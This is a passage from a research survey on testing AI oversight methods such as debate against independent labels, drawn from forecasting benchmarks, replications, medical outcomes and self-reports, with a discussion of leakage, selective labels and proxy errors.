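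*Not So Fast*, published later that month by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although teams outperform individuals. This criticism of the human baseline is fair, but it applies less to Metaculus, where the Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and can read each other's comments. The human lead has almost disappeared on Metaculus too.

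*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of all ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability). A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
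|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

These results don't prove that the two teams are equal, because the 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. Some individuals may also still be better than any single bot. In summer, four of the ten Pros outscored every bot, compared with nine in spring, though rankings of many individuals partly reflect luck. Open contests are weaker evidence. Bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers such contests closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. De Neufville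 works with a company whose bot competes in them.

On these questions, there is therefore no measurable gap between models and superforecasters or Pros, but there is one between models and ordinary people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the median public forecast had dropped within a year from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd, behind many language models. The best model at that time was GPT-4.5, which is now old. Weaker models can also serve as judges. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less.

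Testing on forecasts can show whether an oversight method helps a layperson or a weaker model. It can't yet show that oversight works above the level of the best human forecasters. The labels are independent enough for that, but no model clearly beats those forecasters.

### Running an oversight test on forecasts

A test of debate or critique could work as follows.

1. Researchers choose questions that will resolve after the release of every model in the test. They fix the resolution source in advance and give all arms the same dated evidence.
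2. Each judge writes down a probability before receiving any help. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' prior beliefs in their debate study on factual claims, so that existing knowledge couldn't pass for an effect of debate.
3. The strong model records its own probability, which the judges don't see.
4. Researchers randomly assign judges to a form of help. Some read a debate in which two copies of the strong model argue for yes and no. Others read a forecast with a critique of it, or one-sided advice. A control group gets the same amount of time to think again without help.
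5. Every judge gives a final probability, and the researchers lock all forecasts until the questions resolve. If a resolution is unclear, someone who has not read the arguments rules on it.
6. Researchers score the judge alone, the judge with each kind of help and the strong model alone on the same questions.

The table below shows the Brier scores for one invented question with a true probability of 0.7.

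| Arm | Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Judge after debate | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Strong model alone | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

If the event doesn't happen, the ranking reverses, and debate appears to have done harm. Only an average over many questions can show that it helped. The share of the gap that debate closes also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or Brier scores. The judge moved 0.10 of the 0.18 towards the strong model's forecast, or 56%, but the expected Brier score improved by 76% of the difference, because squared error falls fastest at the start. Partial improvements therefore look larger in a PGR based on Brier scores than in one based on probabilities.

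The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of which debater was honest. Having debaters argue for yes and no adds another problem, because a confident yes and a confident no are both misleading when the true probability is, for example, 0.7. Debaters could instead argue that a stated probability is too low or too high, which would make an honest position possible on every question.

### Related experiments

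Searches found no published experiment in which a weaker judge makes forecasts with the help of a debate or critique and is scored against resolved questions, though three studies come close.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave human forecasters an AI assistant. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about the following five weeks, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to forecast carefully. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. The researchers measured each answer's distance from the true figure in standard deviations of the control group's answers.

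The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly influenced this result. Without it, the errors were 0.67, 0.40 and 0.47, and the careful assistant was significantly better than the biased one.

People may have dismissed an absurd forecast from an assistant and followed a plausible one, but the evidence comes from only two questions, which are too few to tell. Asked directly about migrant arrivals, the biased assistant gave a figure 471% too high, yet its users' error was about the same as the control group's (0.68 against 0.71). On the Bitcoin question, the careful assistant's figure was 49% too low, and its users' error was slightly larger than the control group's (2.10 against 1.99). The paper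 reports the assistants' own errors as percentages of the true value and the users' errors on a different scale, so these figures do not show directly whether people with an assistant did better than the assistant alone.

The other two studies replace the judge with a group of peers. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 resolved Metaculus questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed a group and were given the same information, their logarithmic loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481 (p = 0.017, with no correction for testing four conditions). Groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve.

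Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, obtained larger gains by giving copies of one model different evidence. Each copy saw a shared set of documents and a private set. The copies then exchanged arguments and cited documents, but no probabilities. The method's Brier score was 13.2% better than that of the strongest alternative on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 17.6% better on 231 questions from another benchmark. Most of the gain from deliberation disappeared when no copy had private evidence. The 17.6% figure is more reliable because the researchers had tuned the final adjustment of the forecasts on the Polymarket questions.

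A simple model in the paper explains why shared evidence limits what discussion can do. Suppose a fraction ρ of each forecaster's error comes from shared evidence and the rest from private evidence, and the two sources are independent and equally noisy. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

Averaging cancels some of the error when ρ = 0.5, where the correlation is 0.5, but none when ρ = 1, where the errors are identical. Schneider and Schramm saw no extra benefit from dividing up information, but their extra information had not improved the models' forecasts, so there was probably little useful information to pool. Both results fit the earlier debate experiments with hidden texts. A forecasting test should therefore vary who sees which evidence.

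Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents expert, crowd and AI forecasts side by side, with the reasoning that three AI forecasting companies supplied. Researchers could use such material for a proper test by showing lay judges the reasoning on questions that are still open and comparing the judges' forecasts before and after reading it.

### Old questions and leaked answers

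Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often use questions that have already resolved and ask a model to forecast as if from an earlier date. This practice is called backtesting, and the answer can leak to the model in several ways.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that it has resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. This flaw affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

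Search can also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search for pages from before October 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won that month's Nobel Peace Prize, returned a page dated January 2024 that already mentioned the prize. Rankings can leak information even when every page is dated correctly. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic. A fixed archive and a simple keyword search reduce this problem but give somewhat worse results.

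The model may also remember the outcome from training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date to tell users when answers become unreliable, but the training data may include later material. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 after researchers told it that its cutoff was in November. It may have guessed, since news reports had already discussed the visit. Paleka and colleagues consider the model's release date a safer limit, provided nobody later adds news to its instructions. Schneider and Schramm relied on stated cutoffs, but both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released after the quarter their questions came from.

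*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) separates leakage through inputs from leakage through the model's weights. Cleaning the data set can fix the first but not the second. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't remove what it has learned either. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests for memorization by comparing models from one family, each trained on text up to a different date, to see whether a model does better on outcomes that its training data could have contained. The paper studies models that read central-bank statements, and each year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model has memorized a particular quarter.

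If the judge in an oversight test remembers how a question resolved, its score without help is too high, which leaves little room for improvement. If only the strong model remembers, debate may still help, but the test then measures whether a debater can convey a known fact, much like the experiments with hidden stories.

### Doubtful resolutions and unusual questions

Some labels are wrong even without leakage. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions incorrectly or controversially. Automation makes questions easier to produce but introduces its own errors. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system whose AI agents wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. FutureSearch, the company that built the system, estimates that about 4% of the questions should have been annulled. The system's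 automatic resolver made four errors on 100 questions that an expert had resolved by hand.

A small error rate in the recorded answers can penalise justified confidence. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening and 4% of labels are flipped at random. The recorded answer will be yes with probability 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.04, or about 0.95. Under the logarithmic score, a judge who says 0.95 will do better on average than one who gives the correct 0.99. An oversight method that makes judges rightly confident can therefore score worse than one that leaves them underconfident. People would catch many of these errors by checking the resolutions of the most confident forecasts that were scored as wrong, but they would need to apply the same check to every arm.

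The questions are an unrepresentative sample of future events. Many on Polymarket are about sport and cryptocurrency prices. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues counted, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts. Questions that software writes from old news stories have a further bias, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One data set of this kind included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that data set right.

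Tests also favour events that resolve within weeks or months, and success on those may not carry over to other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were biased in some highly consequential areas. AI may be another such area. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of Alexander's examples is that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A run of errors in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck than a single underestimate.

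### Market prices available to copy

Many questions come with a public forecast that a model or judge can repeat. ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that in an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) calculates how much access to the market price raises scores on ForecastBench. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price available to them, and none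 did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A good independent forecast would often be close to the price too, so a forecast that resembles the price wasn't necessarily copied from it.

A judge in an oversight test who learns the market price during a debate can therefore improve by about 16 points without weighing any arguments. Researchers can hide the price from everyone and keep it out of the strong model's search results, or they can show it to everyone and score only the improvement on it, as Paleka and colleagues suggest for forecasting benchmarks. The second option is easier to enforce but leaves less to measure, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where even an excellent debate can barely improve the score.

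### Conditional and causal questions

People who want advice usually need to know what would happen if they acted. A conditional question, such as "If the Democrats win the next election, will there be a recession the year after?", comes close to this. If the condition doesn't come true, the question never resolves and has no label. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters.

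Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not reveal what causes what. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is already weak before the election. The Democrats win with probability 80% if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. A recession follows with probability 70% in a weak economy and 20% in a strong one, whoever wins. Then

P(recession | Democrats win) = (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49

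The same calculation gives 0.29 if they lose. The correct conditional forecasts differ by 20 points, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

No event can resolve the causal question directly, because only one party wins. A forecaster can ask for separate forecasts that hold fixed the state of the economy and perhaps many other variables. At least one company tries something like this, but according to Alexander nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay with a single change.

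Tests of debate about a policy can therefore easily measure the wrong thing. If a debater argues that a Democratic victory would damage the economy, and the judge raises the probability of recession after a Democratic win from 0.29 to 0.49, the judge's Brier score will improve on average. Scoring on resolved questions will then reward the debate for persuading the judge of a false causal claim.

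## Research results, medical outcomes and other consequences observed later

A delayed outcome is a later consequence of a decision or a piece of work that researchers use to score that decision or work. If a doctor sends a patient home and the patient has a heart attack within a month, the heart attack is evidence about the doctor's decision. If a laboratory chooses one of two methods to develop, a later experiment can show which was better.

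People make the judgments behind delayed outcomes for practical reasons, and those judgments may determine whether anyone ever sees the outcome. For example, there is no test result if a doctor decides not to test a patient, and no score for an idea if nobody tries it. Forecasting questions rarely have this problem, because people write them only to be answered and the answers rarely affect whether they resolve.

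Some delayed outcomes can also settle causal questions, which ordinary forecasts can't. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the treatment at random, so a large enough difference between the groups shows what the treatment did.

### Finished research projects as a test set

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using research that people completed after a model's knowledge cutoff. Such projects contain hard-to-supervise tasks whose answers are now known. In one suggested experiment, an AI agent receives the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project, and researchers compare its continuation of the work with what people did. In another, non-experts work with agents on a problem that has already been solved, and researchers measure how often different team structures and review procedures lead to the correct result. More finished projects are available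 for weaker models with earlier cutoffs.

A research project's measurements can serve as independent labels, but its conclusions are the opinions of researchers and reviewers. The same paper notes that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A test set based on physicists' conclusions in 1880 would have labelled doubt about the aether as an error.

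Asking the judge to predict a measurement is therefore safer, but it leaves out some of the judgments that matter most in alignment research, such as how much researchers can learn about a larger model from an experiment on a small one.

### Predicting which AI method works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from conference papers. Each item describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and the task is to predict which did better on a set of benchmarks. The label is the method that won on more of them. All 1,585 test items include a method published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

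GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time without special training. A version trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers reached 77%. A model had to answer correctly with the two methods presented in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%.

The researchers also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five to a pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). A composite of the best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right on 27 (60%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system runs from about 50% to 78%, so its lead over the majority is suggestive and its lead over the best specialists could easily be chance.

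A further test used unpublished ideas, which rules out leakage from published papers. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. In 21 of 33 cases, the system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the existing method. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Anyone repeating this test should also report the accuracy of always predicting that the new idea will fail to beat the existing method.

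Even simple comparisons like these produce label errors. A language model extracted the results from the papers, and human reviewers then checked samples in four rounds. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over those rounds. The most common mistake was about whether a higher or lower number was better. For example, a higher attack success rate is better in a paper about attacks but worse in one about defences.

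Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected far more pairs (11,488) from public leaderboards. After training on them, a small eight-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But leaderboard entries often come from different papers, and Wen and colleagues had avoided such pairs because differences in tuning or data preparation could decide the winner. Comparisons within one paper reduce that problem but introduce another, because researchers choose the rival methods and usually hope to beat them.

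Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* by using experimental records instead of published comparisons. They collected 2,653 records of changes to how AI models train or run. Each record took an average of about 65 hours to produce on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would help. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.51 across five set-ups. It rose to 0.77 when the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same set-up.

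In a comparison of 13 models on one of these set-ups, the weakest model with access to past records scored slightly higher (0.64) than the strongest without them (0.62). An oversight test could create a gap between the judge and the strong model by showing the records only to the strong model. The judge would then choose between two proposed changes after a debate or critique. A second version should give the records to both, because debate has so far worked best when the judge lacks information, but a future overseer may have the information and be unable to interpret it.

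In an online comment, Wen suggested going further and training agents on superhuman tasks that have objective answers, such as research results. Researchers would then have to keep some of the results out of training so that they could still use them to test the trained system.

### Predictions in other sciences

The best-known early comparison is *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Neuroscientists and models had to pick the original from two versions of a journal abstract, one of them altered to change the study's result. A model's answer was the version with lower perplexity (the less surprising text). Models averaged 81.4% on the 200 items, while the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human average to 66.2%.

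The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Wen and colleagues still consider the task easy, because even a small model with some extra training scores above 80%. Choosing between a real abstract and an altered copy may also require less foresight than predicting a result from the methods alone.

The items that were hard for people differed from those that were hard for models. The correlation between their difficulty rankings was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models, so people might be able to correct a model if it isn't much more accurate than they are. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* therefore combined human and model judgments on a set of items where the models' lead over people was smaller.

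Models do less well when they aren't given two options, one of them correct. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some are multiple-choice, some require a number, and others require a written prediction, which graders scored using criteria written by experts. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored between 14% and 26%, and experts scored about 20%.

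The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models scored around 20% however predictable they rated the experiments. An oversight test on such questions should therefore record confidence as well as answers, since a person who knows when to trust a prediction can contribute even when the model is more accurate. Building the test cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about $830 and 18 hours per question.

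In economics, models now predict the size of effects fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their experiments and compared the models' forecasts with results that appeared in 2026. Half of the forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. These baselines are simple, and a claim of superhuman performance would need forecasts from economists on the same questions.

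Part of that error belongs to the experiments. A study estimates the true effect τ with a standard error SE, so if its estimate is unbiased and f is the forecast,

expected squared error = (f − τ)² + SE²

If a result's standard error (SE) is 0.05, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 0.0025. Vivalt subtracted SE² wherever it was available, which reduced Astra's error to 0.015 on those questions. Anyone who uses research results as labels can make the same correction if they collect standard errors from the start.

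In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 imitate Americans' answers to 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation, so a test that reports only correlation could reward a judge for accepting exaggerated claims.

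Participants recruited through a university forecast the results of a behavioural experiment more accurately when they could question a GPT-4 chatbot. To test oversight, a forecasting study like this would also need the chatbot's own score and an arm with a debate or critique.

A model asked to analyse data, rather than predict a result, may still guess the right answer. *BioStudyBench* (2026) checks for this by running AI agents on recent biomedical studies with and without the data, while restricting what they can look up. If an agent does equally well without the data, its answer is weak evidence of the quality of its analysis. The same control would work for a judge.

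### Published results that are wrong

Journals tend to publish positive findings, which distorts any test set based on them. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Their experiments detect 80 of the ideas that work and give false positives for 45 (5%) of the other 900. If journals publish only these 125 positive results, 36% of them are wrong. A judge who accepts every idea would still score 100% on a test set that labels published results as correct.

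Plans registered in advance reveal some of the results missing from finished papers. For Vivalt's study, language models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans behind 39 papers. Only 5,307 matched a result in the finished papers, and 1,459 remained after further checks on units and wording. Many of the questions were probably lost to bad matching rather than because results were deliberately hidden, but the papers' authors still influenced which questions have labels.

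Repeating studies better shows how often published findings hold up. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) used new data to try to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. They obtained a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counted equally. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the average correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team replicated only positive results, which are more likely than other results to have been inflated by chance.

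A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, and whether a replication counts as failed can depend heavily on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Reanalyzing the original data can also change a label. The Center for Open Science reports that when independent analysts reanalyzed the data behind 100 papers, 74% of their analyses supported the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite. Test builders should fix the criterion before they see any of the judges' answers. Where possible, they should also score predictions of the effect size, because this doesn't need a cut-off between success and failure.

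Whether a claim will replicate is a good question for an oversight test because the label comes from new data. In SCORE, the research programme behind these replications, human predictions were collected by two methods and were right 76% and 78% of the time on each method's best-performing measure. The programme's automated systems did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, explain that these systems were designed to predict what human experts would say. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion moderately well but couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

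In a later contest, teams predicted the replication outcomes directly. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares their scores with a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of predictions | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
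| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The models in the third round still separated strong claims from weak ones, but their probabilities were too high. In the first two rounds, 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with 46% in the third, which drew on health research instead of SCORE. Forecasters who had learned the earlier rate may have relied on it. The same could happen to a judge who practises on one field and then oversees work in another, but 41 claims are too few to tell how serious the problem is.

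### Doctors' readings and patients' outcomes

Medical AI often learns from labels that doctors assign to images, so its test score measures how well it agrees with doctors. Patient outcomes can show what the doctors missed.

Knee osteoarthritis is a useful case because doctors have a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, for judging its severity on an X-ray. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than others, even at the same grade. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes how Pierson and colleagues looked for the reason by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays, using data on 4,172 people. In patients the network had not seen, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's prediction for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from something visible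 on the X-ray that the grade does not measure.

A network trained to copy the grades is very unlikely to have found this. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* covered 359 people in their seventies and found that machine-made grades distinguished women with pain from women without it about as well as clinicians' grades did. Pain scores also have limits as labels. The network trained on them explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade. Patients also reported their pain around the time of the X-ray, so the score is more a self-report than a later consequence.

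*A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* checks predictions against whether the disease had progressed a year later. Two radiologists tried to predict which patients would get worse. They were scored on how often they ranked a patient who worsened above one who didn't, for which guessing gives 50%. The junior radiologist scored 58% and the senior one 60%, and both described most of their choices as virtually random. Human judgment is therefore a poor source of labels here, and an oversight method would have plenty of room to improve it.

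In heart attack care, outcomes can be used to judge a decision as well as a diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital, where doctors had to decide whether to test patients for a blocked artery. A model trained on past tests predicted which tests would lead to treatment. The researchers used these predictions only to find groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what had happened to those patients.

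They found that doctors tested both too much and too little. They estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. But doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the group with the highest predicted risk. Among the untested patients in that group, 8.3% died or had another serious cardiac event within 30 days, above the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test.

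### Selective labels

The heart study couldn't check the model's predictions for untested patients against test results, because those patients had none. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, tests 200 and finds blockages in 40. The true rate could be anywhere from 4% (40/1,000), if none of the other 800 has a blockage, to 84% (840/1,000), if all of them do, and the data alone can't narrow this range.

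The same gap affects an oversight method's score. If a judge correctly predicts the result for 180 of the 200 tested patients, its accuracy over all 1,000 is between 18% and 98%. Comparing two methods is easier, because patients for whom both give the same prediction don't affect the difference in accuracy. If debate gets 180 tested patients right, the unaided judge gets 160 right, and they disagree about 100 of the untested patients, debate's overall accuracy is between 8 percentage points lower and 12 points higher than the unaided judge's.

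Untested patients can differ from tested patients who look similar in the records, and assuming that they don't can lead to large errors. Taken at face value, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model implied 2,738 positive results among high-risk untested patients, ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Doctors also see things that the records omit. When the researchers added heart tracings to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had them.

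Random assignment is the most reliable remedy. If the hospital tests 80 of the 800 remaining patients at random and eight are positive, the best estimate is that 80 of the 800 have a blockage, which makes the overall rate 12%, with a range of roughly 7% to 17% allowing for chance. The estimate holds only if the patients selected take the test. Random testing may also be unethical, since the definitive test for a blocked artery is invasive and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. In AI research the obstacle is mostly money, so a laboratory could run a random sample of the experiments that its overseers rejected. To compare two oversight methods with fewer tests, it could sample from the cases on which they disagree.

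Where nobody can randomise, differences between decision-makers sometimes do part of the job. Suppose one hospital shift tests 200 of every 1,000 patients and finds 40 positives, while another tests 300 and finds 50. The extra 100 tests found ten more, so the rate among patients whom only the second shift would test is about 10%. This calculation assumes that

- patients arrive on one shift or the other as if by chance;
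- the second shift tests everyone the first would have tested;
- the tests are equally accurate on both shifts.

Comparing shifts that test at different rates gives no information about patients whom neither shift would test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used these differences in testing to study deaths, which requires also assuming that shifts affect survival only through testing. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, although more testing had no significant effect on patients overall.

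Another approach is to use an outcome available for both tested and untested patients, as the researchers did with cardiac events in the 30 days after a visit. They had to assume that these events indicated missed blockages, and that doctors hadn't left the patients untested because treatment would have been too risky. They checked the second assumption by looking at patients who had not received a heart tracing, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give on the slightest suspicion.

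If none of these options is available, researchers can report bounds. The range from 4% to 84% requires no assumptions about the missing results. If doctors choose whom to test well enough that untested patients are no more likely to be positive than tested ones, the upper limit falls to 20%. That assumption is plausible for patients as a whole, but an oversight test may focus on the cases where doctors choose badly.

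### Proxies for slow outcomes

Some outcomes take so long to observe that researchers measure an earlier one instead. Any of these proxies can diverge from the outcome it is meant to represent.

| Proxy | Target | How the two can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The quality of a paper | Large fields and famous authors attract more citations, and some citations are criticisms |
| Spending on a patient | How much care the patient needs | Patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of need |
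| A stent or bypass soon after a test | A blocked artery | Doctors sometimes treat patients unnecessarily |
| A cardiac event within 30 days | Harm from a missed diagnosis | Some harm comes later, and some patients go to another hospital |
| A benchmark score | The usefulness of an AI method | Developers can tune a method to the benchmark |

Citations are especially unsuitable for testing oversight because, unlike replications, they depend on readers' opinions. A strong model could collect many citations by writing persuasive but mistaken papers. There may be no good shortcut to use instead, since the SCORE programme compared several measures of research credibility and found them only weakly related.

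The heart study treated a stent or bypass after a test as a proxy for a blockage. Its likely error was counting unnecessary treatment, which would make tests look more productive than they were. That error would work against the study's finding that doctors tested too much. Spending on patients is a riskier proxy. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites it as a measure that can put Black patients at a disadvantage, so an oversight method scored against it could do well by repeating the inequality.

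A proxy can also rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose it agrees with the true outcome 80% of the time. A method that reproduces the proxy exactly scores 100% against it but is right only 80% of the time. A method that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the proxy's, scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Researchers can detect this by waiting for the true outcome on a random sample of cases and checking whether the methods rank in the same order.

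## Records and self-reports

Existing records contain many facts that could serve as labels. A population register lists a person's sex, a phone stores the coordinates of each photo it takes, and court records show who won a claim. People and machines made these records for other purposes, usually before any model had answered the question. A self-report comes from the person the question is about, who often knows the answer better than any outside expert.

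An entry in a record is an independent label only for what it directly records. A hospital chart is good evidence of which drug a patient received, but the diagnosis in it is a doctor's opinion and has the same problems as any other expert answer. Similarly, a court file shows who won the case, but that doesn't establish who was right.

Unlike forecasts and delayed outcomes, records require no waiting, but an answer that already exists can leak to the model. A photo file often contains the coordinates of where it was taken, which testers have to delete before showing the model the image. A model may also have read a published court judgment during training.

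### Which post did a man write?

The blog-post task in Wen and colleagues' paper on unsupervised elicitation is the clearest example of an oversight test with self-reported labels. Each item pairs a man's post with a woman's. The posts and the bloggers' self-reported gender come from the 2006 Blog Authorship Corpus.

The researchers hired five freelance annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing. The annotators judged 100 test pairs to provide a human baseline and 48 training pairs to provide human labels for the model to learn from.

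| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Annotators, 48 training pairs | 53.8% |
| Annotators, 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Llama model using labels from GPT-4o | 77.0% |
| Llama model using labels from the unsupervised method | 79.7% |
| Llama model using true labels | 80.5% |

The unsupervised method's labels were therefore almost as useful as the true ones. The model performed much worse when trained on the annotators' labels.

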